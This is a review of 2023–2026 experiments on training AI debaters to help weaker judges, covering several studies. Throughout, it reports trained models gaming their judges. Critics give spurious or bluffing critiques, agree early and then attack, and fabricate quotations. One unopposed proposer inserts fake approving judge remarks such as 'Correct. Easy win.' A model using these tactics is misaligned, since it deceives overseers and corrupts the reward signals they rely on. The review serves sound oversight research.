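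But after about 50 steps of the longer debate, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The same happened to the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent. Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned what they call a spurious-critique strategy, condemning every proposal in harsh, general terms. It repeatedly said that the solution was incomplete and fell short of a full proof. The problems require an answer, not a proof, so this complaint fits almost any solution, right or wrong.

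In the longer debate, the critic often said in its first turn that the proposal appeared correct, then called it incorrect in its last turn, which the proposer couldn't answer. Presumably the early agreement helped the critic because it left the proposer with nothing to rebut. It would be strange for sincere changes of mind to keep going against the proposal just when the proposer had run out of turns, and to become more common as training rewarded them. This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that a debater's statements followed the structure of the game rather than the debater's view of the answer.

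Wells and colleagues attribute the behaviour to their protocol, because the critic speaks last and gains only by getting the proposal rejected. In an earlier trial without weight updates, where the model could read the results of its past attempts, the debaters reasoned openly about how to persuade the judge.

The researchers also report why they moved away from debates between two proposals. When both debaters could choose their answer, they often gave essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued over superficial details. Neither sincere agreement nor pointless quarrelling is much use for training.

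### How answers improved while verdicts got worse

A judge that rejects right answers can still teach a proposer to give more of them, because training compares the proposer's attempts with each other, so the judge's overall harshness cancels out. These invented figures compare an early critic with a late one on a question that the proposer tries eight times and gets right five times.

| | Early critic | Late critic |
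|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right answer | 90% | 30% |
| Judge accepts a wrong answer | 30% | 10% |
| Average score of the eight attempts | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| Right answer compared with the average | +0.225 | +0.075 |
| Wrong answer compared with the average | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Judge accuracy | 82.5% | 52.5% |

The late critic has reduced the judge's accuracy to little better than chance. Right answers still score higher than wrong ones, so training still favours them, but a third as strongly. This incentive disappears if the critic wins every debate, and it reverses if the critic becomes better at discrediting right answers than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that the proposer still gains by giving its best answer even when the judge will probably reject it.

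Wells and colleagues plot only one random seed, so their plots can't show how much the results vary between runs, though they say that their other experiments gave consistent results. They spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompt, and they did not compare the trained critic with a frozen one. The debaters' prompts also contained a note about seeking the truth, and nobody tested what happens without it. The evidence for an advantage over consultancy is therefore rather tentative. The spurious critiques are better established, since they appeared with both judges and despite the note.

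### What an unopposed proposer learned to write

Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* in August 2026. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the reward comes from a model's verdict. The debaters were versions of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary school students. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which were kept separate from training. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

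The judge voted eight times on each debate. If it accepted the solution in six of the eight votes, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both debaters could reason privately before speaking. In the main experiment, the debate ended after one critique, which was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. For comparison, one proposer argued unopposed before the same judge, and another was trained on the answer key.

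To track the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let *TP* be the number of right answers accepted, *TN* wrong answers rejected, *FP* wrong answers accepted, and *FN* right answers rejected. The coefficient is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √( (*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*) )

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. Accuracy can mislead because, if three quarters of the answers are right, a judge that accepts nine in ten at random is 70% accurate but has a coefficient of zero. In the invented example above, the coefficient falls from 0.62 to 0.23.

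When the proposer had no opponent, the judge's coefficient fell steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. Its main trick was to add approving remarks to its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic, although this condition had no critic. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%.

In one published example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day. The secretary always types the top one and has finished letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 goes on top of whatever is left after lunch, and counted the subsets of the seven earlier letters to get 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary might already have typed it. With *k* earlier letters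 left, letter 9 has *k* + 2 possibilities instead of one, so the correct total is 704. After its calculation, the proposer wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", referring to the absent critic, and then "Correct. Easy win." The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic present, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer did not develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Its peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the unopposed proposer and 77.3% for the proposer trained on the key. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

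(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is uncertain because the 4.67-point difference depends on a single run with the answer key. The lower end of the 95% interval for that run is 75.85%, and if that were the true ceiling, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. The team pooled three runs for the unopposed proposer and four for debate, and estimated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the proposer's. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

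The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when an unopposed proposer's accuracy has peaked at 72.6% and begun to fall, so in practice the choice is between a model whose accuracy is probably already falling and one whose accuracy has levelled off.

Other ways of helping the judge did not work as well. Having it choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than having it assess one. Asking the proposer for short numbered steps gave a lower peak and a steeper fall. In preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* found on ten programming questions that an ordinary critic was enough to stop the proposer overfitting to the judge, and that optimising the critic gave only small, statistically insignificant gains.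 The two results can both be right, because a proposer in training can learn what a fixed critic misses over thousands of debates, which it can't do when answers are only selected from a ready-made set.

### Bluffs, nitpicks and word limits

The DeepMind critic settled on two kinds of attack. It pointed out steps the proposer had really skipped or claims it had not justified, which convinced the judge. It also objected to ambiguities in a problem's wording, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex, but these objections only occasionally won a vote or two and rarely a majority.

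*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes an example of each result. In one debate, the proposer found the minimum of an expression at a value the variables could not take. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another, the proposer correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence and checked both solutions. The critic claimed there was a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its own instructions, and wrongly accused the proposer of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the charge.

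The team set word limits in these debates because the judge preferred longer arguments. Without the limits, the critic soon won on almost every problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's announcement of the work, adds that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed during training, because the critic won so often that the judge's scores no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Even with limits, the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge recognise a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". With a 150-word limit, the critic sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

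A word limit prevents long bluffs but does not make bluffing less attractive. The critiques show that the critic still bluffs in fewer words, and that the judge usually checks its claims. Someone who looked only at the proposer's accuracy would wrongly conclude that the limit had solved the problem. The limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error, which the team acknowledges as a drawback.

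The team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve problems itself, and the critic switched from criticising the mathematics to routinely making up quotations from the proposer's solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The judge often believed these fabrications. Most of the critic's valid criticisms concerned copying mistakes.

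Giving the proposer a rebuttal helped this judge considerably. Its coefficient held up better than with a critique alone, and the proposer's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy in the main experiment, which used the stronger judge. The proposer did not argue fairly in its rebuttals, and began using bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Yet the judge went back to examining mathematical details, perhaps because it now had two confident, incompatible accounts and could not simply adopt one.

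In one example from this condition, the critic asks the judge to look carefully at a derivative, as if it might contain an error, but never claims that the solution is wrong. The derivative is correct, and the proposer says so in its rebuttal and wins. A test for false statements would miss this tactic. The critic's wording closely follows advice in one of the critic prompts, which was to direct the judge's attention to an important step if the critic couldn't find an error.

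### Instructions that reward overrode

The team gave its critic one of two prompts. The default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" whose "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost", to confirm correct solutions, and to criticise only errors that changed the answer. The other told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution was correct. Early in training the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and its behaviour was the same under either prompt.

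The proposer improved over the same period, so a sincere and well-informed critic would have conceded more often, but the trained critic conceded less and less. Ignorance alone doesn't explain this trend very well, since nothing suggests that the critic understood the solutions less well after training.

The reward could also override the proposer's instructions. In a separate experiment, the team told the proposer to work out the right answer privately and then present a wrong one, with a subtle mistake hidden in the reasoning. At first it complied clumsily. In one solution it showed that its method gave no answer and then gave 1,024 anyway, and in another it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy under each protocol was about the same as usual.

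This is only partly encouraging. The reward favored correct solutions because solving the problem was an easier way to satisfy the judge than disguising an error. But a proposer trained with a weakened judge and no critic took about a fifth of the training to learn to disregard the instruction to deceive, and then learned to hack the judge for its own reward.

Another critic was prompted to mislead by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. The reward discourages defending wrong solutions, because a critic that does so loses, but it encourages attacking right ones. With the weakened judge, this critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as usual.

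These prompts are, as the team says, a mild stress test. A model may stop following a deceptive instruction in its prompt as soon as stopping earns more reward, but a model with a deceptive aim of its own might not give up that aim so quickly.

### Did the critic know the answers were right?

A critic might give a spurious critique because it knows the solution is correct and lies, because it can't tell whether the solution is correct and says whatever usually works, or because it has honestly misread the solution. The DeepMind critic experiment described earlier is relevant here.

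With the answer key to learn from, the critic became reasonably good at classifying new solutions, though it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. This rules out the most innocent explanation of the debating critic's objections, that no critic of this kind could have known better. But it leaves open what the debating critic believed. That critic had never practised with the key, so the experiment doesn't show that it could classify solutions well, still less that it did so before writing a particular objection.

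The critic's task, as well as the judge, may have made persuasion slow to learn. The critic had to support right solutions as well as refute wrong ones, and proving a solution right takes more than finding one mistake in a wrong one. The team did not analyse the transcripts from these runs, and it warns that the rewards for classifying and for persuading are not directly comparable.

A better test would ask the debating critic for its view in private, just before the critique and with nothing at stake. If it privately accepts a solution and then calls it fatally flawed, it is insincere. If it is privately unsure but makes a confident accusation anyway, without regard for whether the accusation is sound, it is point-scoring without lying. The critic already reasons in private before it speaks, so part of the evidence may exist, but the team does not report how often that reasoning had found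 the solution correct.

For some tactics, the distinction matters little. When a critic quotes a line that isn't in the solution, it may have had no settled view of the mathematics. Language models also invent quotations when they have no incentive to. But invented quotations became routine when the judge couldn't check them, whereas a critic facing the stronger judge relied more on objections that could survive a check. Tactics that vary with what the judge will believe are a sign of point-scoring, whatever the critic thinks of the answer.

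### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether training could find the right strategies for prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried it with language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and turned each candidate answer into a claim that the answer was correct.

As in the original protocol, the prover broke claims down and the estimator gave probabilities. A stronger language model then checked the last claim several times and took a majority vote. The prover and the estimator started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and trained with separate weights. Guan and Hou later tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

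Their estimator did not play the zero-sum game. It learned from the stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims, by minimising the Brier score

(*y* − *p*)²

where *p* is its probability for a subclaim and *y* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. Guan and Hou chose this because they took the theory to require a truthful estimator. The original protocol doesn't require one, and it saves human judgement for the last round. Their description of the game also leaves out the step in which the prover says whether an estimate is too high or too low. They tested a relative of the protocol with a more generous supply of correct labels.

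Training rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers, and penalized it for moving away from the original model. The prover was updated every fifth iteration, so it received only 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations.

Training had almost no visible effect. The divergence between the trained prover and the original model stayed nearly flat, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear trend. With the larger models, the prover's reward was close to zero and the estimator's scores still fluctuated widely. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 iterations.

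In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it could read the passage. An estimator that always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the claim is true, so it avoids large penalties without giving any information about which claims are true.

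The abstract of Guan and Hou's paper describes agents that "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses or collapse into non-informative equilibria". The uninformative estimates fit the second description, but the results don't support the first. The prover hardly changed from its starting point and mostly lost, so it did not learn to exploit the estimator. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. An estimate of 0.5 is also not insincere if it reflects the estimator's actual uncertainty.

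The paper argues that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. That is hard to accept given its listed limitations, which include small models, shallow debates, noisy verdicts and no training signal for whether the subclaims made sense. The paper also describes two baselines, a model that answers directly and a conventional recursive debate, but the reported results compare the trained system only with a frozen version of itself. The experiment had no dedicated test for obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol exists to solve. It shows that this set-up did not learn, but provides little evidence about what a prover would do once it had learned to win.

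### Why the mathematics experiments differ on hacking

Wells and colleagues found that debate training made the judge's verdicts worse, while the DeepMind team found that it kept them stable. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams use "hacking" to describe the behavior of different debaters. The DeepMind team mainly tested whether a critic prevents the proposer from fooling the judge, and found that it does. Wells and colleagues saw the critic fool the judge, which the DeepMind critic also tried to do.

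| | Wells and colleagues | DeepMind team |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, eight votes |
| Length of a critique | Up to 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic in the main experiment |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose | Rose, then levelled off |
| Judge's verdicts | Got much worse in the longer debate | Stayed stable for much longer than without a critic |

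Critique length probably explains much of the difference. 768 tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or less) are enough for several hundred words of criticism. When the DeepMind team removed its word limit but kept the same models and problems, its critic also came to dominate, so this explanation doesn't depend on comparing different laboratories.

The judge also matters. Wells and colleagues saw slower and milder hacking with a stronger judge, and the DeepMind team saw more bluffing with a weaker one. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 study of programming and logic problems, found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers, and when the judge responded to criticism by checking for itself instead of deferring to the critic as an authority. The standard DeepMind judge worked through the algebra after reading a critique, while the Llama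 judge seems to have given in to strong language.

Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment. Going last may still have made things worse in the longer Qwen debates, where the critic could agree first and attack later.

The DeepMind team proposes another cause. It says that Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of the MATH problems, which would have left the critic few real errors to practise on. The team suspects that Wells and colleagues capped the length of the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. The shortage of errors probably contributed, but the DeepMind critic also faced a proposer that was usually right, so it had a similar incentive to mislead. Retraining the Qwen debaters with a 100-word limit would help separate these causes.

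### A local optimum or a badly set reward

For the critics, the evidence points to the reward. In both experiments a critic that concedes a right answer loses the debate, however well it argues, so there is no better sincere strategy for training to find in those debates. Suppose three quarters of the answers are right. A perfectly informed, sincere critic exposes every wrong answer, concedes the rest, and wins 25% of the time. A less competent critic attacks everything, gets 90% of the wrong answers rejected and talks the judge out of one right answer in ten. It wins

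0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%

Under these rules, a point-scoring critic would match the sincere critic by winning against just one right answer in thirty, and would do better by winning more often.

Training with the Honest Broker prompt was an informal version of the test in which a sincere debater enters the game and training continues. The critic conceded often at first, then drifted into attack. Training from a different prompt led to the same behaviour, whereas a critic stuck in a local optimum might have behaved differently depending on its starting prompt. This evidence is only suggestive, because neither starting critic was especially skilled and two prompts cover very little of the space of possible critics.

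When an answer is wrong, sincere criticism could win, but a critic might still get stuck on general abuse because it never learns to find the error. Nobody has tested this directly. The closest example of such a search failure in these experiments is the slow progress of the critic rewarded for true verdicts, since its reward did not favour bluffing against right answers. But if the judge was too stubborn to be persuaded, the critic had little reward to find. An experimenter could check this with the best-of-n test described earlier, by sampling many honest explanations of each verdict and showing them to the judge.

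It is also unclear whether the proposer plateaued at its best available strategy. Debate training levelled off at 74.7%, while training the same starting model on the answer key reached 77.3%. Better answers were therefore possible, but they might not have won more debates. The cross-play comparison described earlier found that both debaters stopped improving against opponents from nearby stages of training, which is consistent with either a local optimum or the best available strategy. The DeepMind team could test this by having the proposer trained on the answer key debate the critic from late in training. If it did better than the debate-trained proposer before the same judge, debate training had stopped short of a better strategy. If it did worse, the judge might be failing to reward better answers, or the proposer trained on the answer key might never have learned to explain itself to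 a weaker reader.

The flat curves in Guan and Hou's experiment can't settle the question for prover-estimator debate either. The prover barely changed, and its rewards were so noisy that they may not have distinguished better strategies from worse ones.

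## Whether stronger selection for winning favours the truth

The reinforcement learning runs of 2026 each followed a proposer and a critic through training. Since 2023, other researchers have been trying to measure more generally whether judges reach more correct verdicts, and proposers give more correct answers, as debaters get better at winning. If accuracy rises with debating skill, a developer has some reason to keep training, but if it falls, more training would make the answers and verdicts less accurate.

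In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who ran the New York University experiment with human debaters, treated a rise in judge accuracy as debaters get stronger as a sign that developers could safely keep optimising. He also said that studies up to then had shown only that supervisors can become more accurate, whereas the goal is to train models that are more accurate themselves.

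### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues compared only two levels of skill, by having human debaters and OpenAI's GPT-4 argue about the same kind of question. Human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies when people argued, and in 78% and 80% when GPT-4 did. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so clumsy at this that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Greater skill therefore seemed to help judges in debate and hurt them in consultancy, but neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from the human one.

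Ansh Radhakrishnan was the first to train debaters to see whether judges become more accurate as debaters get better at winning, in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. A version of the company's Claude 2 wrote one argument for each of two answers, without seeing the argument on the other side. Reinforcement learning rewarded the argument that the judge preferred and penalised the other. The debaters' Elo ratings rose, and best-of-n selection raised them further, but judges were not clearly more accurate with the higher-rated debaters. Radhakrishnan thought the models of the time were probably too weak for the trend to appear. Training the judge on questions with known answers did raise its accuracy, from 73.1% to 77.7%.

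In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of debaters. They used several language models and made some more persuasive with best-of-n selection, or by having another model criticise a draft before the debater revised it. There was a clear trend for judges to be more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. With the strongest debaters, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. But judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

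That study doesn't quite isolate selection for winning. The underlying language model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, so the upward trend partly reflects differences in ability between models, and more capable models understand the story better. Arcadia Alignment also notes that the best-of-n selection used a placeholder for the opponent's turn, so it picked arguments that persuaded the judge when nobody had argued the other side.

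Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a single small open model, Llama 3 8B, and changed only its training. They used preference training that compared pairs of speeches for the same side. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. Similarly trained consultants also persuaded the judge more often, but judge accuracy did not change. An earlier report on the project, *NYU Debate Training Update*, found that accuracy rose with skill even in comparison conditions that lacked debate's distinctive features, so the contrast with consultancy may depend on details of the set-up.

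| Study | What made debaters stronger | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People instead of GPT-4 | 78% to 84%, not significant | 80% to 74%, not significant |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection | No clear trend | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | Abler models, best-of-n selection, revised drafts | Rose | Fell |
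| Arnesen and colleagues | Preference training | Rose by 4 points | No clear trend |

All four studies assigned the sides and hid the story from the judge. Because the sides were assigned, the line could not show debaters becoming more willing to say what they believe. Hiding the story makes quotations unusually persuasive, because software marks them as genuine and the judge has little other evidence. A debater that cares only about winning will quote the story if quotations win debates, and the story usually contains better quotations for the right answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that in earlier work, debate's advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage.

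### Why an unopposed persuader makes the judge worse

The falling line for consultancy looks like strong evidence that persuasion without an opponent works against the truth. Some of it is simple arithmetic. Suppose a consultant persuades the judge a share *c* of the time when it defends the right answer, and a share *w* of the time when it defends the wrong one. The experimenter assigns each kind of answer half the time, so

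win rate = (*c* + *w*) / 2

judge accuracy = (*c* + 1 − *w*) / 2

Suppose the judge never rejects a right answer, so that *c* is 1. Its accuracy is then 1.5 minus the consultant's win rate, so if the consultant wins 90% of the time, the judge is at best 60% accurate. Arnesen and colleagues report that the judge in the study by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. With any judge that agreeable, accuracy would have fallen as consultants won more often. Arnesen and colleagues trained their own judge on human verdicts to make it less agreeable, and accuracy in consultancy then stayed flat.

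An agreeable judge can't agree with both sides of a debate. This gives debate an advantage over consultancy, but the advantage doesn't depend on the debaters refuting each other or being honest. To see how much refutation added, Arnesen and colleagues gave the judge two consultants' speeches side by side, one for each answer, each written without knowledge of the other. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 68% for a single consultant and 77% for a real debate. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing both cases rather than from refutation.

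People don't seem well protected from a persuasive model when it has no opponent, either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded people who were unsure of an answer about equally well whether they argued for a truth or a falsehood. Falsehoods did relatively worse only when the person was already confident of the truth. Models gained less from arguing for the truth than human persuaders did, and the paper suggests this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

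### Both sides get better

In debate, Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend. They rated each debater separately on arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and the gap was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings. This is the best support in these studies for the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

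But the gap can widen even when a model gets much better at arguing for falsehoods. Here are invented ratings for one model before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating when defending the right answer | 100 | 400 |
| Rating when defending the wrong answer | 0 | 200 |
| Judge accuracy when the model debates a copy of itself | 64% | 76% |

The judge is right more often after training, so the line rises. But the model has also gained 200 points at defending wrong answers, enough to win 64% of debates against its untrained self defending the right answer. The right answer wins more often only because the model improved even more at defending it. Anthropic's update reports that unequal debaters seriously reduced judge accuracy, as these numbers would lead one to expect. If a developer trains a debater on both sides and later uses it without an equally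 strong opponent, the user gets a model that is better at defending wrong answers, without the protection such an opponent provides.

Arnesen and colleagues print a debate between two copies of their fully trained model about why a family in a story is travelling. One copy claims the story explicitly gives missionary work as the reason, and the other claims it explicitly gives money. In the next turn, the first says the story mentions no financial motive, and the second says it mentions no religious one. Since the copies have the same weights and have read the same story, at least one of them was claiming far more certainty than it had, unless the model had no view of its own.

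The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. The trained consultant quoted less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The debaters also did well with a judge they had not trained against. Across stages of training, their win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. So the debaters had probably learned to give evidence that judges in general find useful, while the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

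Debaters may have learned to quote more because selection for winning favours good reasons, or because quotations score points with a judge who trusts nothing else. The software can confirm that a line appears in the story, but not that it means what the debater says it means. The debater assigned the wrong answer also learned to quote more.

### Selecting programs, puzzles and proofs

In Arcadia Alignment's 2026 experiments, unlike in the story debates, the proposer gives its own answer and the judge sees the whole problem. The experiments also directly measure proposal accuracy, which is what a developer would want training to improve.

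The main set had 28 questions from three sources: LiveCodeBench, which contains programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, which contains puzzles about inferring the rule that transforms coloured grids; and miniF2F, which contains theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. The team chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly on more than 5% but at most 60% of attempts, so that selection could improve the results.

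Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, critiques and rebuttals for the best-of-n method described earlier, with 50, 50 and 20 samples respectively. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each debate and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The score was the probability it gave to "yes".

When the team selected solutions on the judge's score alone, accuracy on the grid puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points, but on the programming problems the proposer's accuracy fell while its win rate rose.

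An ordinary critic was enough to stop this on the programming problems. It also made the proposer win less often and raised accuracy on the Lean proofs. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles, but lowered it on Lean proofs, where the proposer's win rate rose more sharply. The team doesn't explain this drop. Perhaps the judge couldn't run the proofs and gave too much weight to a confident defence, since the prompt told the proposer to defend its proof whether or not it was valid.

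Longer debates also give the model more text to reason in, so the team tried giving the proposer that extra length as private thinking instead. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean proofs. This suggests that the proposer needed more time on the proofs rather than more criticism.

Selecting the most damaging critiques, the step that most resembles training a critic to win, made almost no difference to accuracy on average. On five of the ten programming questions, however, stronger selection found critiques with a working counterexample and accuracy improved, while accuracy fell on the one question whose pool of critiques contained no working counterexample. The general pattern held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

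Finding no effect is only limited evidence that stronger selection doesn't help. Picking the strongest critique makes the result depend on a few samples, so the estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger, and the team says it could have missed a small benefit. The questions may also have been too easy to show a benefit, because the ordinary critic had already solved most of the problem. Arcadia Alignment thinks a better critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one.

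The debaters also had no private reasoning, to save money. The critic therefore had to look for errors in front of the judge. It often announced a flaw, worked through an example, admitted that the solution was right, and tried again. Sincere argument requires withdrawing false charges, but these withdrawals gave the judge reason to doubt the critic by the time it found a real error. Selection for the most damaging critique would tend to remove these admissions, by favouring either critics that find the real error first or critics that never admit a mistake.

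### More critiques or harsher ones

A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post offers a further explanation for the missing effect. Sampling many critiques can help because the experimenter can either average the judge's scores, which cancels out some of the noise, or pick the most damaging critique. The follow-up found that averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems with both a critique and a rebuttal.

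Suppose a right answer scores 0.6 on average after a critique and a wrong one scores 0.5, but scores vary from critique to critique with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one critique of each answer will put the right answer ahead about 64% of the time. Averaging over ten critiques of each reduces the standard deviation to about 0.06, and the right answer then comes out ahead about 87% of the time. This improvement doesn't require more skilful or honest critics, because the judge's scores already slightly favoured the right answer and averaging reduces the noise in them.

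In this method, even the "ordinary" critic is an average over 50 critiques, so part of the gain from adding a critic may come from repeated measurement. A training run with one critique per answer wouldn't get that benefit in the same way. The gain is therefore also weak evidence about whether competition between the debaters favours the truth.

### When a weak judge benefits from a critic

If harder selection of critiques doesn't reliably help, the next question is what makes a critique useful. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using existing models that they did not train to win. The judge was always weaker than the debaters at solving the problems. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. The researchers compared this setup with one in which a consultant also defended its own answer.

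They measured the judge with macro-F1. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted, on a scale from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for rejecting wrong answers. Like the Matthews coefficient, it is low for a judge that accepts everything. If 60% of the answers are right, that judge scores only 0.375.

The table compares debate with consultancy. The accuracy changes come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's later post about the work. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it checked the solution itself.

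| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | +10.9 | 100% to 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | +10.8 | 88% to 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | +7.6 | 99% to 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant | +1.3, not significant | 82% to 31% |
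| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant | +0.6, not significant | 67% to 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, and the researchers consider this figure more reliable. Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three pairs that gained, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected right answers about as often as before.

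The results fit the condition mentioned earlier, that the critic must classify answers better than the judge and the judge must check the criticism for itself. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic. In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage isn't enough by itself. With so few pairs, the condition is still a hypothesis, and the researchers can't fully separate it from the models' general ability.

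Rebuttals made little difference. In the pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. This agrees with the results of Arnesen and colleagues' one-turn debates, but Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals helped on two of its three subjects. Their value may therefore depend on the task or on how hard the proposer has optimised its answer.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* adds mathematics problems and reports that debate did better than consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. In one of those five, debate did no better than showing the judge only the proposer's solution. The gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 on mathematics of 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate. The proposer's speeches in its own defence had misled the judge, and the critic only offset that effect. With the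 larger Qwen pair, debate did help on mathematics, raising the score from 0.641 with the solution alone to 0.690 after a full debate.

The post also gives some reason to doubt how carefully the judges check. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because critics make their mistakes on harder questions, but the researchers still suspect that the judge often just approved the critic's view. The table's high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they exclude verdicts the judge got wrong.

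A judge that follows a well-informed critic will do well as long as the critic reports what it finds. These critics had no reward for winning, and when they made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers. The critics in the reinforcement learning runs instead learned to attack right answers. Training could therefore make a critic's speeches much less useful to the judge even if the critic could still tell right from wrong as well as before, and so still met the first part of the condition.

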